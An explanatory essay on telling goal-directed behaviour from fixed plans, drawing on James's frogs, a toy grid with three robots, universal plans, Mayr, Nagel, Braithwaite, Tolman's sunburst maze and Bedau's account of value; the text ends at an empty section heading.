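# Goals and fixed plans: how to tell whether an agent is pursuing an outcome or carrying out set behaviour

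## Goals, plans and policies

Behaviour is goal-directed when it aims at an outcome and does not merely end in one. Biologists apply the idea to a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, psychologists to a rat that presses a lever to get food, and engineers to a robot that crosses a room to a charging point. They agree about many of the cases but much less about what the cases have in common. Goal-directedness is hard to identify in practice because a single successful run can look the same whether the system directed its behaviour towards the place it reached or ran through a set series of movements that happened to finish there.

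The American psychologist William James illustrated the difference with two comparisons in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918). The first is between iron filings and Shakespeare's Romeo. Filings fly straight to a nearby magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card and stay there, although the way round its edge is short. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is between them, but if a wall blocks him, he climbs it or finds another way past. The second comparison is between air bubbles and a frog, both rising from the bottom of a pail of water. If an inverted jar is in the way, the bubbles stay trapped beneath the glass, although they would escape if they moved down slightly to the rim. The frog also swims straight up at first, but when the glass stops it, it searches about, swims down again and comes out under the rim.

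James describes the frog's behaviour as "the fixed end, the varying means". Romeo also has a fixed end and can change his path to it indefinitely, whereas the filings have a fixed path, and whether it takes them to the magnet depends on accidents. The difference shows only when there is an obstacle, because on open ground Romeo and the filings move alike.

James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the mark of mind. The examples don't require so strong a conclusion, and James knew of experiments that complicated it. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued from this that the leg had moved for the purpose of wiping. If the irritated skin had simply set off the right leg, as a trigger fires its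 own barrel of a shotgun, the stump would have waved in the air and the left leg would have stayed still. James adds that the stump sometimes does just that. He also reports that the wiping movements of a frog with only its spinal cord intact vary so little that they resemble those of a jumping-jack on a string.

James cites the argument to show which test the physiologists relied on, without endorsing their conclusion. In his next chapter he concedes that reflexes and deliberate acts are all suited to some end, so an outside observer might be unable to tell them apart. Some writers had therefore credited reflexes with feelings we are unaware of, while others denied that consciousness contributes anything even to voluntary action. The two camps agreed on what the frogs did but disagreed about what produced it. A test for goals can leave out consciousness and keep the structure of James's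 test, which is whether the agent reaches the same outcome by a different route when circumstances change.

### Three robots on a grid

An *outcome* is a state of the world that behaviour can bring about, described without saying how it is reached. A *goal* is an outcome at which a system's behaviour is directed, though there is disagreement about what makes behaviour directed at an outcome. The remaining terms are easiest to explain with a small example.

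A robot is on a grid of nine cells, with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. It starts in A1, the bottom left corner, and its destination is C3, the top right. It moves one cell at a time. If it tries to move into an edge or a blocked cell, it stays where it is.

The *plan robot* stores four commands: right, right, up, up. This is a *fixed plan*, a sequence of actions decided in advance and carried out whatever happens along the way. The robot does not check whether a move has worked. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) describes such machines as blindly following a plan. She accepts them for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings, but not for intelligent agents elsewhere.

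A *conditional plan* has branches. For example, an agent might go right to B1, then continue right, up, up if C1 is open, or go up, right, up if it is not. This plan handles only the obstruction its author anticipated, a blocked C1, and fails if C2 is blocked instead.

The *rule robot* goes right if it can and otherwise up. This rule is a *policy*, which gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, in this case every cell and every arrangement of blocks. The rule doesn't mention the destination. A policy need not be good, or even use what the agent observes. For example, the textbook page *Policies* lists "always bring the umbrella" as a policy, alongside bringing it only when the forecast is rainy.

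The *replanning robot* reads an up-to-date map with its destination marked. At each move, it works out a shortest open route from its current position and takes the first step. If several routes tie, it prefers one that begins to the right. *Replanning* means working out a new route to the same outcome after the situation has changed.

The empty grid has six shortest routes from A1 to C3, each four moves long. All three robots take the one through B1, C1 and C2, so someone watching a film of the run could not tell them apart.

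### A policy is fixed as well

Sorting the robots by whether someone settled their behaviour beforehand works badly, because a complete policy is also settled beforehand. With C3 as its destination, the replanning robot can face 9 × 2⁸, or 2,304, situations, each consisting of the cell it occupies and the state of the other eight, open or blocked. A programmer could run the route-finder once on each situation, write down the first move (or "stay", where no route exists) and load a fourth robot with only this list. The fourth robot would never plan anything, but it would match the replanning robot move for move, wherever anyone put the blocks.

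The same point arose in robot planning, where Schoppers (1987) proposed universal plans in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. A classical planner receives a starting state and a final state and returns a sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner receives only a goal condition, so it cannot assume any particular course of events and has to specify reactions to anticipated situations. The robot then carries out different parts of the plan depending on how its surroundings behave.

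Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, define a universal plan as a function from states to actions, and prove that for any goal there are two ways to build one that succeeds wherever success is possible. The first is a table that lists, for every state from which the agent can reach the goal, an action that shortens the shortest remaining route by one step. The second is a planner that, at every step, finds a shortest plan from the current state, outputs its first action and discards the rest. If the two break ties in the same way, they are the same function, and no observation of behaviour could tell them apart.

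The table is quick to consult but can be enormous, since a world of 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. The planner is compact but may be slow. Jonsson and Backstrom show that universal plans cannot in general be both small and fast, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A machine of modest size that copes with a large world is therefore unlikely to contain the full table.

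Replanning does not guarantee that an agent reaches its goal. Jonsson and Backstrom give an example of a planner that has a valid plan at every step but never reaches the goal, because each new plan begins by undoing the last action. On the grid, a robot that accepted any open route could step from A1 to B1, choose a new route that leads back through A1, step back, and repeat this forever. This is why the replanning robot has to take a *shortest* route.

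A fixed rule can be very short. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* gives a navigation program of three lines. If the robot is at the target, it does nothing. If the straight path to the target is clear, it follows that path. Otherwise, it applies the same program to a point beside the obstacle. The robot checks these conditions continuously and acts on the first line whose condition holds. The program never changes, but the robot still goes round obstacles and adjusts its course if someone moves an obstacle or the target during the run. By James's criterion, the robot is pursuing an outcome, as Romeo is.

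Calling behaviour "fixed" therefore does not by itself mean that it has no goal. The plan robot has a fixed series of actions, whereas Nilsson's robot has a fixed way of choosing actions based on its circumstances, so its actions can vary while the outcome stays the same. It is harder to say whether the list of 2,304 entries has a goal of its own or whether only the programmer who computed it had one. The same doubt applies to a lookup table that plays a game perfectly.

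### Intention, program or system

In his John Dewey lectures at Columbia University in 1977, the American philosopher Ernest Nagel sorted accounts of what makes a system's behaviour count as directed at an outcome into three groups. He called them the intentional view, the program view and the system-property view.

The intentional view starts from a person who has a goal in mind and acts to achieve it. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the view appeals partly because it needs no backward causation. The intention comes before the act, so the future outcome does not have to cause anything. Nagel objected that the view cannot handle organisms without beliefs and intentions, the subsystems of organisms, or machines. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to extend it to any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a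 tadpole's development into a frog seemed to him plainly goal-directed, yet he could see no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire.

The biologist Ernst Mayr's program view is the clearest statement of the idea that goal-directed behaviour is arranged in advance. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) calls a process teleonomic if its goal-directedness comes from a program, meaning information that exists before the process starts and steers it towards a goal. Mayr holds that the program is material and that the goal is already coded in it, rather than lying in the future. A falling stone has an end point but no goal, because only natural law governs its fall.

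Mayr distinguishes closed programs from open ones. A closed program's instructions are contained entirely in the DNA, and Mayr thinks that most instinctive insect behaviour is closed in this sense. An open program leaves room for what the animal learns during its life. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent, but learns which object to follow through an early form of learning called imprinting. Because Mayr's distinction concerns where the instructions come from, a closed program need not be a fixed plan. An animal could inherit a policy that covers every disturbance, or learn a fixed sequence such as right, right, up, up.

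Mayr and James differ on the importance of correction. James treats a change of route as the sign that an agent has an end in view. Mayr grants that living processes constantly meet disturbances and that feedback corrects for them, but he regards feedback as an aid to precision and the mechanism that starts the behaviour as essential. A program that led to its end point without being able to correct errors would seem to satisfy Mayr's definition, though it is exactly the kind of case James wanted to exclude.

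One of Nagel's objections to the program view, as Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, was that a program may control the knee-jerk reflex, yet the reflex lacks the persistence of a goal-directed process. He also found the line between open and closed programs hard to apply in practice. Mayr saw no reason to exclude reflexes ("Why not?"). He argued that the eyelid is programmed to shut against an approaching object and serves an end by doing so, while the knee jerk may be just an irrelevant property of certain nerves. This reply saves the definition only by judging reflexes by their usefulness, which is not part of how Mayr defines a program.

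Nagel's main complaint was that we call behaviour goal-directed without seeing the program behind it, so the judgement must rest on something else. Patrick Suppes agreed with him in a 1980 review of *Teleology Revisited*, the volume that reprints the lectures. Okasha disagrees, and seems right, because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. But the complaint still counts against using programs as a test, since Mayr himself says that biologists infer the program from the behaviour. Okasha's own worry is that the genome responds so much to its surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor for it. A robot, however, literally has a program, and an engineer can read the code.

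Nagel favoured the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. His example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Such a system has *plasticity*, the ability to reach an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence*, the ability to return to its course after a disturbance. Nagel added a further condition to exclude simple physical cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The view doesn't require a mind or a program, so it applies to people, tadpoles and machines. Okasha thinks attempts to make it work have failed, chiefly because a process's actual behaviour doesn't determine which goal it has, if any. He accepts that how the process *would* behave in other circumstances might narrow the possibilities, but he would prefer to look for an internal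 representation of the goal.

On the intentional view, all three robots are alike, unless a destination marked on a map counts as something like an intention. The program view does not separate them either, because each follows instructions laid down beforehand that bring it to C3, although Mayr came to regard human artefacts as mere analogues of living things. The system-property view could distinguish the robots, but the run on the empty grid is not enough to do so, and someone has to move each robot or block its way.

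## Changing the starting point and blocking the route

The test starts from a guess about the outcome. Someone who suspects that the robots are heading for C3 keeps that guess fixed, starts them in different cells, puts obstacles in their way and counts how often they reach it. The count should show whether the robots have plasticity and persistence, the two properties at the centre of Nagel's system-property view. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of a falcon that flies towards its prey from any part of a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Tugby defines a disturbance as whatever would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

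### Scoring the robots

On the open grid, the plan robot reaches C3 from every cell. Its first two commands (right, right) take it to column C wherever it starts, its last two (up, up) take it to row 3, and the edges stop it from going any further. For example, from B2 it moves right to C2, bumps against the right edge, moves up to C3 and bumps against the top. An observer who varied only the starting point would see it pass every test. But it succeeds only because C3 is a corner, and on a larger grid it would finish two cells right and two cells up from wherever it began.

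The robots perform differently when a cell is blocked. Suppose that each one starts from A1 and that someone blocks one of the seven cells other than A1 and C3, a different one on each run. The plan robot arrives in 4 runs, the rule robot in 6 and the replanning robot in all 7. The plan robot succeeds when the blocked cell is A2, A3, B2 or B3, none of which is on its route. These blocks are not disturbances in Tugby's sense, because the robot would arrive without compensating for anything. The blocks on B1, C1 and C2 are disturbances, and each of them prevents the plan robot from arriving.

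| Test | Plan robot | Rule robot | Replanning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, eight starting cells | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| From A1, one blocked cell (7 cases) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| From A1, block on the usual route (3 cases) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Any start, any one blocked cell (56 cases) | 46 | 52 | 56 |
| Any start, block on the usual route (10 cases) | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Across all 56 combinations of a start and a block, the plan robot arrives 82 per cent of the time without ever correcting its course. A high success rate can therefore come from trials in which few of the obstacles matter. The success rate should count only the trials in which the system's usual route would have failed.

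From A1, the rule robot fails only when C2 is blocked. It goes right to C1, where it can move neither right nor up, and stays there. To get out, it would have to go back to B1, away from the destination. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) discusses an imaginary rock with a similar limitation. John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan had proposed defining a rock as seeking the centre of the Earth if it always takes the path that is fastest over the next short stretch. If such a rock is released above a bucket, it drops in, although going round the bucket would get it to the centre sooner. An obstacle is most informative when the agent has to move away from the destination to get past it, as James's frog did when it swam down to the rim of the jar.

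The replanning robot's map shows the block before the robot sets off, so the robot never enters C1. It retreats only if someone blocks C2 once it is in C1. In that case it goes left, up, up and right, and arrives after six moves in all.

Moving a robot during its run is a different test from moving it beforehand. The plan robot's commands work when it starts from A1, but if someone lifts it back there from B1 after its first move, it carries out its three remaining commands and finishes in B3. The other two robots choose each move based on the cell they are in, so being moved back to A1 is the same for them as starting there.

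Another reason arrival alone proves little is that a robot moving at random between open neighbouring cells would also reach C3 eventually, whichever single cell was blocked. On the open grid it would take 18 moves on average from A1, compared with 4 by the shortest route. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) allow for this by measuring how a system travels. They define persistence as how much more likely the system is than chance to move towards the goal after a perturbation, and they judge plasticity by how much longer its path is than a direct one as the starting distance grows. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and found that both properties varied by degree and were partly independent of each other. They set no threshold above which a system has a goal, and they intend the measures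 for systems that most people already agree are goal-directed.

### Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite formally defined plasticity in 1953. For a system in a given initial state, the surroundings, *f*, determine the chain of events that follows. Braithwaite called the set of all surroundings that lead to the outcome the *variancy*, φ, and a system is plastic if φ has more than one member. An observer can predict that the system will reach the outcome without knowing which route it will take. The observer needs to know only that the surroundings the system is likely to meet, ψ, all fall within φ.

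There are eight possible surroundings when a robot starts from A1 with at most one block. The plan robot's variancy contains five of them, the rule robot's seven and the replanning robot's all eight. The plan robot is therefore plastic under the definition, although it takes the same route every time. Braithwaite accepted this kind of result. He cared that a system could reach its goal in a variety of circumstances, whether or not it used a variety of means. φ is therefore useful for prediction, but a poor way to tell a goal from a fixed plan.

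Gerd Sommerhoff's *directive correlation*, from 1950, does require the means to vary. It relates a response *R* and a circumstance *E*, which occur at the same time, to a later outcome *G*. Both must depend on some earlier variable *C*, for which Sommerhoff coined the name "coenetic variable". The response is directively correlated with the circumstance if, over some set of values of *C*,

1. every change in *C* changes both *R* and *E*, and
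2. the matching pairs of *R* and *E*, and no other pairs, lead to *G*.

Suppose a person decides to block either A2 or B1. The decision is *C*, the resulting arrangement of the grid is *E*, and the robot's route is *R*. With A2 blocked, the replanning robot goes through B1, C1 and C2. With B1 blocked, it goes through A2, B2 and C2. Both routes would fail if they were swapped, so the replanning robot passes the test for directive correlation. The plan robot fails because its commands are the same whatever the person decides. The rule robot passes because it takes the same two routes as the replanning robot, and it would fail only if the person could also block C2. A verdict of directive correlation always applies to a particular set of circumstances, and a system can pass on a small set and fail on a larger one.

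The definition also excludes a robot that just happened to vary its route on the day of the block, since its route would not depend on *C*. The experimenter should therefore choose and change the obstacles instead of waiting for them to appear.

Nagel's 1961 definition concerns a system's parts. Suppose a system with parts *A*, *B* and *C* is on course for an outcome *G*, and *A* changes so much that the system would miss *G* if *B* and *C* stayed the same. Nagel called the system "directively organized" if, for any such change in *A* within a certain range, *B* and *C* change in ways that bring the system back on course. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. When the ship moves, the sound reaches the torpedo from a new angle, and the torpedo's parts act on one another until the rudder has turned it towards the ship again. Moving the ship is enough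 to show that the torpedo corrects its course, but an observer would have to open the torpedo to find out which parts make the correction and whether they meet Nagel's condition.

### Signals from the goal

An influential account of how systems correct themselves came out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock does not,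 although it runs in an orderly way.

In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. Signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors contrast this with a snake striking at a frog. The strike is too fast for a nerve signal to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. The snake can adjust its aim if the frog moves before the strike, but it misses if the frog moves during the strike. The strike therefore shows plasticity without persistence, and an experimenter who only varied the frog's position beforehand would not detect the lack of persistence.

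The article isn't quite consistent about such cases. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require signals from the goal at some time. Yet their examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback include a machine set to hit a lamp but unable to sense light. They avoid the difficulty by reserving "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback.

Goals that can't send a signal also pose a problem. Lee and McShea recall Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. The replanning robot gets no signal from C3 either, only from the mark on its map, and it would go there just as reliably if the mark were a mistake. Information about the goal guides such a system, and that information may be out of date or false.

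Feedback can also make a system fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it swings too far one way, the light drives it back too far the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. An observer who only counted arrivals would record none, although the light guides the machine throughout. The observer would have to look at the direction of each correction to see what the machine was steering towards.

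Feedback better explains how the headless frog wiped off acid with its other foot. Pflüger and Lewes's comparison with a shotgun leaves out that the acid keeps irritating the skin until something removes it. A mechanism that tried the nearer foot first, and then the other if the irritation continued, would behave much as the frog does. James reports that in many frogs the stump of the nearer leg moves about without effect, there is a pause, and then the other foot goes rapidly to the spot. This sequence rules out a single fixed movement, but it doesn't show that the spinal cord contains anything more than a short rule.

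The disturbances a frog can cope with depend on how much of its brain is left. James describes frogs whose nervous systems were cut at different levels. A frog with only a spinal cord stays on its back when turned over. If it also has its cerebellum and medulla, it rights itself at once, but it slides off a board when the board is tilted. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres jumps over or swerves round an obstacle between it and the light. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that these frogs often escaped from under a glass bell by swimming down to the rim, and that a brainless frog could turn over with one leg sewn up, which takes quite different movements from usual. The frogs differ by degrees, much as the rule robot and the replanning robot do, and no single cut marks the point where a frog stops having goals.

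### A target and its basin

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* applies the same idea to whole physical systems, without first separating an agent from its surroundings. A configuration is a complete state of the system. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes some walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball during play is likely to change where all of them come to rest.

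Flint also gives an example in arithmetic. A program looks for the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2),

which is a small step down the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)². From 1 it moves to 1.004 and continues up to about 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

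The basin is smaller than Flint's essay claims, however, because it does not include every number that the computer can represent. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program settles on *minus* the square root of 2. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there. From 100 it jumps to about −3,899, and each later step overshoots by more than the last. Small changes near the expected answer would not reveal any of this, so an experimenter has to make larger ones to find where the basin ends.

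The clause about perturbations may look redundant, because a system pushed to another configuration in its basin will still reach the target, exactly as if it had started there. But this holds only if the configuration includes everything that affects what happens next, which for the plan robot means its cell and the commands it has yet to carry out. With nine cells and between zero and four commands left, the robot has 45 configurations on the open grid, and only 21 of them lead to C3. Varying the start tests only the nine with all four commands left, all of which succeed. An experimenter can produce most of the failing configurations only by interfering during the run.

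Flint measures a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops moving towards its target. A self-driving car may cope with being on a different street but not with damage to the memory that holds its program. The definition also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, so meeting it is not enough to show that a system has goals.

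### Rats in altered mazes

Psychologists ran tests like these on animals well before most of these definitions existed. In 1918 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry connected purpose with *docility*, in the old sense of teachableness, and the psychologist Edward Tolman adopted the term. Tolman called behaviour docile with respect to an end if an animal that failed to reach the end began trial and error and came to select the more efficient attempts. Docility therefore involves learning as well as correction. The rule robot isn't docile, because with C2 blocked it will get stuck in C1 on its hundredth run just as it did on its first.

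The rival view was that a rat in a familiar maze carries out a chain of movements. *The Analysis of Maze Learning* (1935) recounts that some experimenters had noticed rats touching the walls while learning a maze, or after someone altered it, but not during perfect runs. They concluded that touch guides the rat at first and that the feel of its own movements gradually takes over, so that each movement sets off the next.

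D. A. Macfarlane tested the idea in 1930. He taught rats to swim through a flooded maze, then put in a raised floor so that they had to run through it. Swimming and running use the muscles differently, yet the rats still took the correct turns with little disruption. A fixed chain of muscle movements can't explain this, but a fixed series of turns can, because "left, right, right" is the same instruction whether a rat swims or runs. Ruling out a fixed series of turns required blocking the route.

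Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, blocked the trained route in an apparatus now called the sunburst maze. They first rejected a definition implicit in Tolman's earlier work, that a hungry rat "expects" food at a place if it runs down the path it was trained on. Such an expectation is no more than a habit. Under their new definition, the rat expects food at the place if it takes the path that points directly there when the experimenter blocks the trained path and offers several others.

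The experimenters used 56 female rats. During training, each rat crossed a round table, went through an alley and followed a path that turned left, right and right again before a long straight section to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp just behind the food box. After five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and placed 12 six-foot paths round the table at intervals of 10 degrees, with six shorter ones beyond them. Three rats never chose a path. Nineteen of the other 53 (36 per cent) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen among the 12 paths at random, four or five would have taken it. Only 9 per cent took either of the two paths closest to the old route, which a rat repeating its habit slightly inaccurately would be expected to choose.

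The lamp complicates this result because path 6 led towards both the lamp and the food. Tolman and colleagues replied that rats merely attracted by the light should also have taken the neighbouring paths, 5 and 7, but only five rats in total did. This reply isn't decisive, because every rat explored more than one path before choosing. They took about three and a half minutes on average, so a rat drawn to the lamp had time to find the path that led closest to it. The experiment held the supposed outcome constant, but two possible outcomes, reaching the food and reaching the lamp, were in the same place.

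### How the shortcut fared

In most later experiments, subjects did not show a preference for the shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) covers 13 studies, including the original, with 47 experiments between them. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no clear preference. None of the six studies from the first 20 years after the original reproduced its result, and the first positive finding came from a group of four blind rats.

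Duvelle and Grieves identify several oddities in the 1946 experiment. Tolman and colleagues did not score the six short paths, which all led away from the food. When a rat took one of them, they counted its second choice instead. The rats came from strains that another psychologist had bred for good or bad performance in mazes, and they had just spent 18 days in a different maze. Tolman's laboratory may also have kept the home cages in the test room, and a year later Ritchie found that rats in another maze were steering by their home cages. None of these oddities clearly accounts for the result. Two later groups copied the apparatus and training schedule closely and still did not reproduce the shortcut result.

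David Olton argued that the rats preferred neighbouring paths as a detour towards the food, since a sensible animal would try to rejoin the familiar route beyond the block. If so, rats should favour whichever neighbouring path is more likely to cross the old route, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across the experiments. They think the rats were more likely repeating, as closely as the new layout allowed, a response that the old surroundings had come to trigger. However, untrained rats also showed some preference for the neighbouring paths, so part of the effect must come from the maze itself.

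Experiments with people make it harder to treat failure to take the shortcut as evidence that an agent has no goal. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built a virtual version of the maze. When it had no distinctive cue near the goal, participants did not choose the corridor that led most directly there. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* reports three further experiments, in which participants either kept to the route they had learned or headed for the light. Extra landmarks, or better information about their own movements, made no overall difference. These people were presumably trying to find the goal, but they didn't know, or didn't work out, which way it was.

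The shortcut test therefore requires an animal both to pursue the food and to work out where it is from a place where the animal has never had to do so before. Tolman and colleagues attributed the failures in their own experiment to the second requirement, and expected more of the rats to find the shortcut after a few more days of training. Later experimenters gave some rats many more than the original five runs, up to 100 correct ones, but this did not lead them to take the shortcut. The longer training may have strengthened the habit instead. A fairer test of the goal alone would block one familiar route and leave another familiar route open.

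Some goal-directed behaviour never reaches its goal, so an observer can't identify the goal by counting how often the agent reaches it. Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse or for a bird. The usual answer is that the cat's goal depends on what it *would* do if a mouse appeared. Tugby doubts that anyone can turn this answer into a complete definition of goal-directedness without counterexamples or circularity. An experimenter can still release a mouse on one occasion and a bird on another, and see which the cat chases.

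## Why a marble in a bowl passes the test

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back down. So it has both plasticity and persistence, as does a pendulum that air resistance brings to rest at the lowest point of its swing. Hardly anyone thinks marbles and pendulums have goals, but they don't carry out fixed plans either, because their paths depend on where they start and what pushes them. Showing that something isn't carrying out a fixed plan is therefore not enough to show that it has a goal.

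In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the task of finding a condition that excludes cases like the marble. The condition can't exclude everything that settles into a steady state, since the water content of the blood, Nagel's own example of a goal-directed system, also settles into one.

Requiring detours around obstacles, as in James's test, would rule out the marble, but it would also count a stream as goal-directed and exclude a thermostat. If someone glues a matchstick across the slope, the marble comes to rest against it, much as the iron filings stay pressed against the card. A stream has no goal, yet when it runs into a fallen log, the water rises until it spills over or flows round the end. A thermostat is a standard example of a goal-directed machine, but it has no detours to take. If someone opens a window, it just keeps the heating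 on for longer.

### Six ways to exclude a pendulum

Nagel and others assumed that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals, and they looked for the kind of complexity that was missing. Bedau examines six conditions meant to capture that complexity. They concern deflecting forces, which push a system away from its end state, and restoring forces, which bring it back.

The least demanding condition is that at least two independent variables govern the system. Variables are independent, or "orthogonal" in Nagel's term, if any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. An idealised pendulum fails because only gravity governs its return. Bedau's rubber pendulum passes because its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, and the strength of gravity doesn't determine the temperature. A pendulum hanging from a balloon also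 passes, because air pressure controls the balloon's height and gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises.

These additions make little difference because they can change how quickly the bob returns, but not where it comes to rest. For a small swing, the bob's angular acceleration back towards the vertical is (*g*/*L*)*θ*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, *L* the length of the pendulum and *θ* its angle. The rubber band varies *L* and the balloon varies *g*. Almost every real pendulum has some extra variable of this kind, so the condition excludes only ideal ones.

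A pendulum can pass the test even if we count only the extra variables that help to bring the system back. This restriction would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums, which have only gravity. The body would still pass because it has two independent means of restoring the water content of the blood: the kidneys take water out and the muscles release water into it. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism pull the bob back independently, but the magnet hasn't given the pendulum a goal.

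A defender of the test could require the restoring forces to be coordinated, which gravity and magnetism are not. Bedau replies that the kidneys and muscles are not coordinated either, since each responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood. If responding to the same concentration counts as coordination, the magnetic pendulum also meets the requirement, because gravity and the magnet both act according to the position of the bob.

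Another proposal requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes pendulums, because the laws of physics tie the two together. But it also excludes most systems that do have goals, because a persistent system's restoring forces match whatever deflects it. Nagel therefore revised the condition to disregard any match that the system itself brings about.

His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because the way the machine is built links the two, not a law of nature. Bedau points out that the match between the forces on the marble also depends on the structure of the bowl as well as on the laws of nature. If someone shatters the bowl, a push on the marble no longer produces a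 force back towards the centre.

The last condition, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces must not be simple and direct. A woodpecker searching for grubs would satisfy this condition, and a marble would not. But the connection in a pendulum can be made as indirect as anyone likes without giving the pendulum a goal. In one of Bedau's versions, a steel bob on a rubber band hangs from a second pendulum, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature of the rubber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

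Bedau's replies rely on shared intuitions about which systems have goals, and Tugby, in *Teleology*, doubts that such intuitions can support firm conclusions. Tugby also considers requiring negative feedback from something like a sensor, and thinks this clearly excludes marbles and pendulums.

It excludes them only for someone who looks at the mechanism, however. Suppose the bowl is shallow and full of syrup, so that the marble creeps down without overshooting. Its distance *x* from the bottom then changes at the rate

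d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*,

where *k* depends on the shape of the bowl and the thickness of the syrup. An air-conditioning unit that heats or cools in proportion to the gap *x* between the room's temperature and its setting can obey the same equation. In both cases the gap halves again and again at equal intervals, so the two graphs could be identical. The difference appears when someone warms the thermometer with a hand. The unit will start to cool a room that was already at the right temperature. Nobody can mislead the marble like this, because it responds to the slope beneath it and not to a reading of where it is.

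### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau argues that the marble has no goal because nothing benefits from its behaviour, not because it is too simple. On this view, a system's behaviour is goal-directed only if it is good for something that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs a continual supply of it.

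To test the idea, Bedau keeps the marble and bowl as they are and adds a beneficiary. In one case they are part of an imaginary creature's organ of balance, and in another someone uses them to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that being part of something larger can't explain the change, since a marble and bowl could also be part of a complex solar system in which nothing had a goal.

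This comparison changes the reaction as well as the benefit. The creature corrects its posture when the marble moves, and the person acts on what the marble shows, but nothing in the solar system uses the marble's position. A fairer test would keep the reaction and remove the benefit. Tugby recalls an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener that comes close to this, a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, though its designer didn't intend it to be. If the weapon follows them round corners, we would naturally say that it is pursuing them, even though nobody wanted it to succeed and nobody benefits when it does.

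Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and concedes in a note that it needs loosening, since the behaviour need not be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. The weapon is a problem even for the looser version, unless the designer's original hopes are enough to satisfy it. The condition also does not distinguish a goal from a fixed plan. If the plan robot's owner benefits when it arrives at C3, the plan robot satisfies the condition as well as the replanning robot does.

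### Fields and degrees

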